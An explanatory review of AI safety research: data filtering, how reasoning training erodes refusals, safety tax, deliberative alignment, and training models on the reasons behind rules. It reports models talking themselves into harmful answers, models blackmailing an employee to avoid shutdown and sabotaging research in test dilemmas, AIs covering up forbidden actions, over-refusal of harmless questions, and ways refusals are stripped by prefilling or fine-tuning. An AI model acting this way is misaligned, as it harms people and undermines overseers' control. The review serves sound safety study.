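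But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about such weapons made little difference to what its models could do. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thought a filter broad enough to work would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. He expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations. Wei thought filtering might still make sense for subjects with little legitimate use, such as research papers on how to control AI systems.

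O'Brien welcomed the statement but asked for the evidence behind it. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. What replaced the deleted documents also mattered, because in his own project, adding general biology had made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

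Others in the discussion asked what had changed since August 2025, when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported favourably on filtering. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since filtering in Chen's study lowered accuracy on harmful questions by only about three percentage points. Wei described narrow filtering as having "relatively small effects", which seems a fair summary of that result too.

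O'Brien proposed making two models to address the harm filtering does to science. A company would train one model on filtered text and offer it to nearly everyone, then train a copy on the missing material for biologists who had registered in advance. Anthropic, which has also worked on confining such knowledge to removable parameters, now calls ordinary filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities.

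Neither method addresses looking things up. One participant restated Wei's case as a dilemma. Even if a filter worked perfectly and the model knew nothing dangerous, the model could still find the information with a browser. The developer would then need to train it not to do so or monitor what it did, and a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

This argument is strong for a company that runs its own model and can watch how people use it, but it assumes that the monitoring works reliably. If monitoring sometimes fails, a model that has to search for every fact at least produces more activity to detect. Another participant pointed out that a model trying to sabotage its developers or evade their monitoring might have to rely on what it can do unaided. Filtering could still be useful in that case.

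Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the monitoring and add a browser, so the developer can't rely on monitoring instead of filtering, and a filtered model can still look up what was removed. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can retrain them or put the missing information in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He also found Moonshot's results weak and thought that news coverage had missed this.

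He also criticised his own work, saying *Deep Ignorance* had concentrated on what filtering could achieve and should have put more weight on how it fails. In 2025 he had played down attacks that use a search tool, arguing that a person with the tool could read the sources without a model's help. He put this down to thinking of models as chatbots. By autumn 2026 he was using agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him a great deal even though he could write the code himself. A model that can find twenty papers, combine their methods and correct its own mistakes gives its user much more than the papers alone would.

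O'Brien still considers filtering a useful first step, and wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt. He expects this to be hard. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied abstract, but retraining undid this protection.

### Could a clever enough model re-derive anything?

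One reply to Wei's statement argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle rediscover any existing dangerous technology without internet access, because people had discovered each one at least once. A commenter on *Deep Ignorance* had similarly objected that a model with enough knowledge of physics and chemistry might reinvent a weapon from a description of what it does. If that is right, a filter would have to remove the general knowledge and reasoning that make the model useful.

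But people made those discoveries by experiment as well as by reasoning. A model can work out that decane has 75 isomers because the number follows from the rules of bonding. Decane's boiling point comes from measurement, but a model that had never seen the figure could still estimate it well from neighbouring molecules. Nonane, with one carbon fewer, boils at 151 °C, and undecane, with one more, boils at 196 °C. The midpoint is about 173 °C, and decane boils at 174 °C.

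The same method does worse on the melting point. Nonane melts at −54 °C and undecane at −26 °C, so averaging them gives −40 °C for decane, but the actual figure is −30 °C. A more capable model might know that chains with an even number of carbons pack together more tightly, use octane and dodecane instead, and come within four degrees. Greater capability helps here only because someone has measured the neighbouring alkanes and the property changes in a regular way.

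Errors also compound. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten settings that the model has to estimate, and each estimate is good enough half the time. All ten will be good enough in only about 0.1% of attempts. Thinking longer won't show the model which estimates are wrong, because it has nothing to check them against. Someone with a laboratory might be able to test one setting at a time and finish after about 20 trials. A more capable model could help choose the trials and interpret the results, so fewer should be needed, but some would still be necessary.

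Some practical knowledge is never published. To test models on such knowledge, Wallace and colleagues asked biologists with doctorates to write down procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. The biologists then introduced errors, and the models had to work out what had gone wrong. The test covers 52 procedures, with three questions on each. Wallace and colleagues state the general point as a limitation of their study: "Many harmful capabilities come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning." They accept that restoring the filtered documents might therefore have made gpt-oss more dangerous than their reinforcement learning did.

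Software is much closer to the isomer problem. In Moonshot's test, the source code and the compiled program contained most of what the model needed, and it could run each attempt to see whether it worked. A model could discover by trial and error what it had not read. This probably explains much of why filtering had a weak effect on hacking and a stronger one on biology, although the biology models were also far smaller and researchers filtered their data from the start of pretraining. The two subjects overlap, though. An attacker has to explore a real network to learn how its owner has arranged it, and some biology questions can be answered by calculation.

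The facts a model is least able to derive are often the easiest to look up, because the people who measured them usually published the results. Filtering the training data can keep these facts out of the weights, and a model without a browser may be unable to recover them. Once the model can search the literature, the protection depends on whether the results are public and whether anyone controls the search.

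## What does training for reasoning do to refusals?

Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, even when the training material is harmless. Developers can restore them with few examples, but doing so may make the model reason somewhat worse or refuse harmless questions. Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so weaker refusals make that knowledge easier to get.

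### How refusal training works

Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then usually apply reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. The resulting refusals are often formulaic. When Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024).

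The opening words of a refusal largely determine whether the rest of the answer is harmful. Before refusal training, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. With Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

Refusal training could therefore succeed by changing little more than the first words of an answer. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and measured, at each token, how far the trained model's predictions differed from the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

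D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to token w, and the sum covers every possible next token. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which is why Qi and colleagues call this kind of training shallow.

The researchers suggest two reasons why models learn to refuse mainly at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally start to comply and then refuse halfway through. And in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for it. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' chance of producing one rose from near zero to over 50%. Adding training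 examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust.

### Where a reasoning model makes the decision

Whether an ordinary chat model refuses is largely settled within its first few words. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers, and the answer depends on them.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow. It tries a design in which the model assesses the request, states a decision and then responds. The differences between the trained and untrained versions spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards, so the safeguard had moved from the answer's opening words to the text before them.

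Training a model to reason can help it refuse harmful requests, because it can work out the purpose of a disguised request before answering. But the model can also use that reasoning to find reasons to comply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and ranks three reasoning models as the safest, including both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. However, it reports that post-training and distillation can systematically weaken safety.

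### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with six updates on 100 harmful examples, raising its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a developer trains a finished model on something else. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studies an unusual form of this, in which the model justifies complying in its own reasoning. A jailbreak is normally a user's trick for getting past a model's refusals, but the requests in this study were made plainly, without any trick.

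The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 families. Their reasoning training used harmless material. The s1.1 models were trained to imitate worked solutions to 1,000 science problems and puzzles. UniReason was trained on 47,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning alone, and RStar-Coder was trained on reasoning about code. The set also included DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning.

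Yong and Bach gave each model 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and had a language model rate the final answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded before reasoning training, and between 60% and 95% succeeded afterwards. The threshold for success was a rating of 2, so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

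Self-jailbreaking appeared in the reasoning behind roughly 20–60% of the successes, depending on the model. In one example, the user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The chain of thought included the possibility that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request mentioned one. Other chains of thought included claims that the request was fictional or hypothetical, that answering might do some good, or that a legal exception might apply. GPT-5 did the classification, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 examples.

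The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before making an excuse to comply. When Yong and Bach asked only whether each request was safe, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. The excuses didn't come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the training data for s1.1.

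Yong and Bach propose that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that the excuses then lower its internal estimate of how harmful the request is. To test this, they looked for patterns of internal activity linked to compliance and to perceived harm in the Qwen model that s1.1-7B started from. They found these patterns using pairs of instructions that pushed the model towards opposite behaviour, such as helping or refusing. Even before s1.1-7B began reasoning, harmful requests produced strong activity in the compliant direction, whereas in the original Qwen model they produced strong activity in the opposite direction.

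They then measured how these patterns changed over single sentences of reasoning in 102 hand-labelled examples. A self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse, the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern after an excuse brought back many refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses cause some of the harmful answers, but it comes from one small model, and much of the compliance across all the models involved no excuse that the judge could detect.

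Yong and Bach repaired the refusals with very little data by retraining s1.1-7B from the Qwen model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, and its science and mathematics scores did not fall. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, which someone reading only the final answers would miss. The excuse no longer led to a harmful answer because the model had become less compliant overall.

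### Whether the kind of reasoning training matters

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions may weaken refusals more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model's answers are checked automatically. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after each kind of training on five sets of harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning, but fell by 3 points after RLVR.

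The average for RLVR looks better than it should, because it includes models that were unsafe to begin with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set, and one RLVR run cut this to 38.0%. The results for models that had already learned to refuse are more useful:

| Model and training | Harmful answers, largest prompt set |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% |
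| The same, after RLVR on code | 14.9% |
| The same, after RLVR on mathematics | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% |
| The same, after RLVR on mathematics | 15.7% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on reasoning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

With 1,000 prompts in this set, the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be chance, although the same model hardly changed on the four smaller sets. RLVR seems to weaken refusals, though much less than imitation does.

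Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a model's answer to a prompt can follow several paths, and each path has some chance g of earning the reward and some chance s of being safe. RLVR usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best the model can do is then to multiply the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and rescale. Its average safety changes by:

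Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), measures whether safe paths tend to be rewarded. If safety and reward are unrelated, it is zero and the model stays as safe as before.

This argument's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. A harmful request earns no reward during mathematics training, so the formula predicts no change in how the model answers it. But the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt. Because refusing a mathematics problem never earns a reward, training could strengthen a habit of attempting whatever the user asks, and that habit could carry over to harmful requests. Yong and Bach's results fit this, since they list UniReason and Nemotron as trained only with reinforcement learning and still found high rates of harmful answers. Longer training or a weaker penalty for drifting might explain why those models fared worse than Cho and colleagues'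 models, but neither study tested this.

### The cost of restoring refusals

Restoring refusals after reasoning training can undo the training's benefits. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this loss its name in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one version and long reasoning written by another model in the other.

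| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals removed almost all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The long ones removed about half the harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by only seven points. On another model, LIMO-32B, the long refusals lowered the score on a science test by eight points without reducing harmful answers at all. "Harmful" is a broad category here, and the example that Huang and colleagues show in full is a question about what the f-word is in Spanish.

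Safety training may reduce reasoning ability partly because the refusals are worded differently from the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had the model restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. The model, s1.1-7B, initially averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original short refusals cut this to 18.5%, while training on the restated ones cut it only to 48.7%. The share of safe answers was 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the restated versions. Restating helped much less with STAR-1, a carefully written set of safety reasoning, where it raised the reasoning average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

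Yong and Bach also took their 50 examples from STAR-1, but their model lost no reasoning skill. They used a twentieth as many examples and mixed them into the reasoning training, while Xie and colleagues added safety training afterwards. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could restore refusals. Much of the safety tax may therefore come from training on more refusal data than the model needs, without including reasoning problems to maintain its reasoning skill.

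Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by controlling the direction of each update. Their reinforcement learning mixes harmful requests with reasoning problems and works out a separate update for each, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that would undo the reasoning one:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

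If a model had only two weights, with a reasoning update of (1, 0) and a safety update of (−1, 2), the method would change the safety update to (0, 2). The safety update would then no longer push the first weight in the direction opposite to the reasoning update. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small updates.

The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. That second average includes a six-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Without the correction to the updates, the model scored about 2.5 points lower in mathematics and one point lower in coding, so the correction accounts for only part of the good result.

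But safety training also made the model refuse more harmless questions. It refused about 5% of harmless questions chosen to look harmful before the training and 48% afterwards. When Sun and colleagues added harmless questions to the training, it still refused 22%. A reasoning benchmark would never show this change, because questions such as mathematics problems give a model no safety reason to refuse.

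Sun and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Before training, R1 gave safe answers 94.6% of the time on a test that scores both reasoning and answers, but its reasoning passed only 38.0% of the time. Training raised these figures to 98.8% and 73.0%, while R1's score on a general knowledge test fell by just over a point. Another language model set the rewards by grading the reasoning, so some of the improvement may be in how the reasoning reads to a grader.

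### When a model keeps learning during use

Test-time reinforcement learning updates a model's weights while people are using it. Normally the weights stay fixed during use, however long the model reasons. The model answers each new question many times, and the training process treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. This can improve a model's mathematics without an answer key, but it also turns whatever users type into training data.

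In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tried this on five small Qwen and Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Learning from competition mathematics alone barely changed how often most of the models complied with harmful requests, though one became much safer. When the researchers added harmful requests to the questions, most models refused more. One Qwen model's compliance with one set of requests fell from 36% to 2%, but on another set, where it already complied 82% of the time, compliance rose to 94%.

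Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. That fits most of their results but not all. A smaller Qwen model went from complying with 74% of the requests in the last set to complying with none. This is probably because the method counts votes by comparing only how answers end, and refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers vary. If 17 of 64 attempts are refusals with the same ending and the other 47 each end differently, the refusals win the vote and the method rewards them, even though most attempts complied.

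Mixing ordinary instructions into the mathematics training raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models with reported results, perhaps because the method had rewarded following instructions. Adding harmful requests lowered mathematics scores in every model, by 1.5 to 14 percentage points compared with training on mathematics alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended up getting none of the problems right. Some answers had turned into stock phrases, so part of the apparent gain in safety may come from models that had stopped responding properly to anything.

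### Training safety separately and merging it in

Developers can also avoid the conflict by training two models and merging them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging worked best in an early comparison of ways to reduce the capability lost to alignment, though some loss remained. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of this approach in an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

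Reflection trained two "teachers" from the same mid-trained model. One learned coding, mathematics and tool use through a very large run of reinforcement learning. The other learned to be safe, accurate and helpful, and its safety training included reasoning about written rules. A third model, the student, first imitated examples from both teachers' training and some of the teachers' own answers. It then wrote its own answers to new prompts, and training reduced the KL divergence between its probabilities for every possible next token and those of one of the teachers, averaged over all the tokens in the answer. The coding teacher supervised all the coding and mathematics prompts, and the safety teacher all the safety prompts.

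The student kept nearly all of the coding teacher's skill. It scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against the teacher's 97.3%, and 81.1% on a set of real software bugs, against 80.6%. Its largest loss in the published comparison was about three points, on another coding test.

Reflection reports the effect on refusals as relative changes from stage to stage. Working backwards from the finished model's scores gives roughly these figures:

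| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teacher after fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| Safety teacher after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Merged model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the safety teacher too cautious, probably in part because its safety data contained five harmful prompts for every harmless one. The merged model answered most of the harmless requests again but lost more than half of the gain in refusals. Reflection saw the same pattern each time it repeated the process. Merging therefore seems to have protected reasoning well but passed on the teacher's refusals only in part. Because the student had already imitated both teachers' examples, isolating the effect of merging would require a comparison with a single model that had the same training in sequence.

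A merged model might also behave like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like, which Reflection calls "split-braining". Reflection tested this by putting hard reasoning problems into casual conversations, and the model solved them about as well as before. However, small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, sometimes had no effect, and models needed stronger cues before they behaved like the safety teacher. For refusals, the more worrying case is a harmful request that looks like an ordinary coding task. The conversation test doesn't cover that case, although the safety teacher's training did include dangerous tool-use tasks.

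## Does it help to teach a model the reasons behind its rules?

Models that learn the reasons behind their rules behave better in most published tests, including some that look different from the training examples. But some of their old behaviors remain after this training, and nobody has published an experiment on whether the benefit lasts through long reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. The approach appeals to developers of reasoning models because, although a model can use its chain of thought to find excuses for complying with a request, it can also use it to check the request against a written policy.

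### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI used this idea, which it called deliberative alignment, to train its first reasoning models. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI says earlier chat models complied with some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones because they had to answer immediately and had to work out the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. Some developers had written the rules down, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional AI method, but by OpenAI's account they used the text only to label answers and didn't teach the model the text itself.

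Deliberative alignment starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI gives it a request and puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI drops the bad ones. It then deletes the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model has to learn what the policy contains to reproduce the reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, with the second model setting the rewards. People write the policies but don't have to write or label any answers.

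In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked how to take payments that the police couldn't trace, disguising the request by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, recognised the disguise as a trick, went through the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and decided to refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It also did well on kinds of request that its safety training had not covered. However, these finished products differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policies.

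Outside researchers have tried the method on small open-weight models, with weaker results. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), Pathmanathan and Huang had seven reasoning models write policy-based reasoning, then trained six ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters cut the 14-billion-parameter student's score on general tests by about half.

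The students were also inconsistent. Many requests that a student answered harmfully on one attempt got safe answers in more than half of eight attempts. Mostly safe answers offer little protection if the user can keep asking. If a model answers a request harmfully three times in eight, someone who asks three times has a 76% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that a student's internal activity was closer to the original chat model's when it gave a harmful answer than when it gave a safe one. As a safeguard, they had the student write eight answers and returned the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 28–35% on three sets of harmful prompts, and by 22–48% when the students had also been through reinforcement learning. The method requires generating eight times as many answers, and before reinforcement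 learning it lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%. Anyone running an open-weight model could also skip the selection step.

These students may have kept more of their old behaviour than o1 did because they were small, they imitated another model's reasoning instead of learning from their own, and training updated only a small set of added parameters.

### From refusing to answering safely

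A refusal policy depends on guessing what the user wants. OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave the earlier model o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

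Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. It builds on deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general information, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer is very helpful (h = 1) but clearly breaks the policy (s = 0), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe (s = 1) but barely helpful (h = 0.1), which gives a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might be just as safe but more helpful (h = 0.6), which gives a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets the highest reward by being as helpful as the policy allows.

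Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That gain partly reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal scores one point and a refusal with safety advice scores two. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the other model's.

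The remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is also a better model in other ways, so the training method may not account for all of this improvement. The researchers graded each answer separately, so these figures don't measure how much a patient user could assemble from many partial answers.

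### Training on advice to other people

A model working as an agent can do harm even when no malicious user asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas to see whether they would become misaligned, that is, act against their developers' intentions. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the employee.

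Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, which was almost entirely conversations without tools. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

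The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
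| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | About 3 million | 19% |

The researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, so that the answers would discuss values. They deleted these instructions before training. OpenAI does much the same with its policies. The AI avoids the wrong action in both of the 30-million-token sets, so the better result must come from something else in the answers.

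In the advice set, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The AI declines to pick a number, explains why people in the company should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The last row of the table shows that the subject matter alone had little effect. Almost all the benefit appeared when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document setting out the values and behaviour it intends for Claude.

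Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour works better than only showing good behaviour. The results support this, though rewriting an answer may also improve it in other ways. A stricter test would train one model on the rewritten answers and another on the same answers with only the explanations removed.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on something close to a test can therefore make the test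 worse at detecting misbehaviour without making the model much safer.

### Changing what a model expects of AIs

If a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation is unfamiliar, a developer can try to change what it learns there. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary conversations. Few of the documents resembled the blackmail test. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as the researchers added more text.

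The researchers found that documents taught the contents of the constitution better than conversations did, possibly because models get most of their factual knowledge from documents. But a model can learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. In a related experiment, Anthropic found that training on artificial documents only sometimes gives models genuine beliefs.

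Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the same idea from the start of pretraining, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. One model trained on ordinary web text, and a second trained on that text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

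| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. O'Brien, who worked on the study, says this is why filtering was not among its central recommendations. The result fits the earlier evidence that filtering is a poor way to change a model's dispositions. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it, so the model also learns why the action is wrong.

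Much of the benefit lasted through ordinary post-training. Both models went through fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. When a system prompt then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, so a developer could add them to an existing base model. They lowered scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points on average.

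The nine percent result may still make the method look better than it is, because the scenarios in the second column had the same two-option format as those in the first and covered similar themes. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column and none for those in the second. Kutasov and colleagues' audits show how much it can matter to test a model in situations that look nothing like its training.

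### Where the protection failed

The effect of the added documents survived harmless retraining. However, the documents did not protect Tice and colleagues' models against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. O'Brien reports that pretraining on good examples didn't help when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on risky advice. This is a serious gap because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on bad advice.

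According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, Evans thinks that narrow training of this kind can change a model's idea of which character it is playing. He also thinks stronger models are more vulnerable. If he is right about the mechanism, the failure is a little surprising, because one might expect a model trained on many documents about well-behaved AIs to keep that character. Perhaps the documents make the good character more likely at the start without making it harder to dislodge. O'Brien and his colleagues have since tried giving models, in advance, an innocent explanation for bad behaviour in later training data. He describes the results as modestly positive but not ready for use in products.

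### A less hopeful assessment from Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He finds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, and after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

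*Teaching Claude Why* conflicts with Lindsey's view less than it first seems to, because it also reports alignment training that generalised poorly, namely the 30 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The difference may be that Lindsey is describing what usually happens, while Kutasov and colleagues are describing what happens with their best data. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. This fits Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts, because it suggests that the training had tied good behaviour partly to a name.

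The kind of test probably matters more. The blackmail scenario was designed to be vivid. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying its purpose was to give policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people". A model can hardly miss that blackmail is an ethical question. But getting around an access restriction to finish a coding task may look like ordinary problem-solving, so an agent may never consider the principles it would apply to blackmail. If this is the explanation, models trained on the reasons behind their rules should do well in obvious dilemmas and worse in routine work where breaking a rule looks like a technical fix. Nobody has published a comparison of the same models on both.

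Broader training data might narrow the gap. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when its chat-based safety training included more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools, even though it never needed the tools. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, proposes going further by training models on decisions such as whether to evade human control. It also warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Written principles can also be flawed. When Anthropic tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 conflicts between values, it found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the companies' guidelines.

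### Whether the values survive reinforcement learning

The order of training affects how much later stages could erode a model's values. In OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment, safety training comes after the model has learned to reason, so that earlier stage can't erode what safety training teaches, though safety training at that point can weaken reasoning. Anthropic teaches the constitution before reinforcement learning, which could then erode what the model learned from it. The published experiments cover only some of the possibilities.

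| First lesson | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about Claude's constitution | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness, in a smaller Claude model | The benefit remained and behaviour kept improving |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs | Fine-tuning and preference training | Much of the benefit remained |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs | Fine-tuning on risky advice | No protection |
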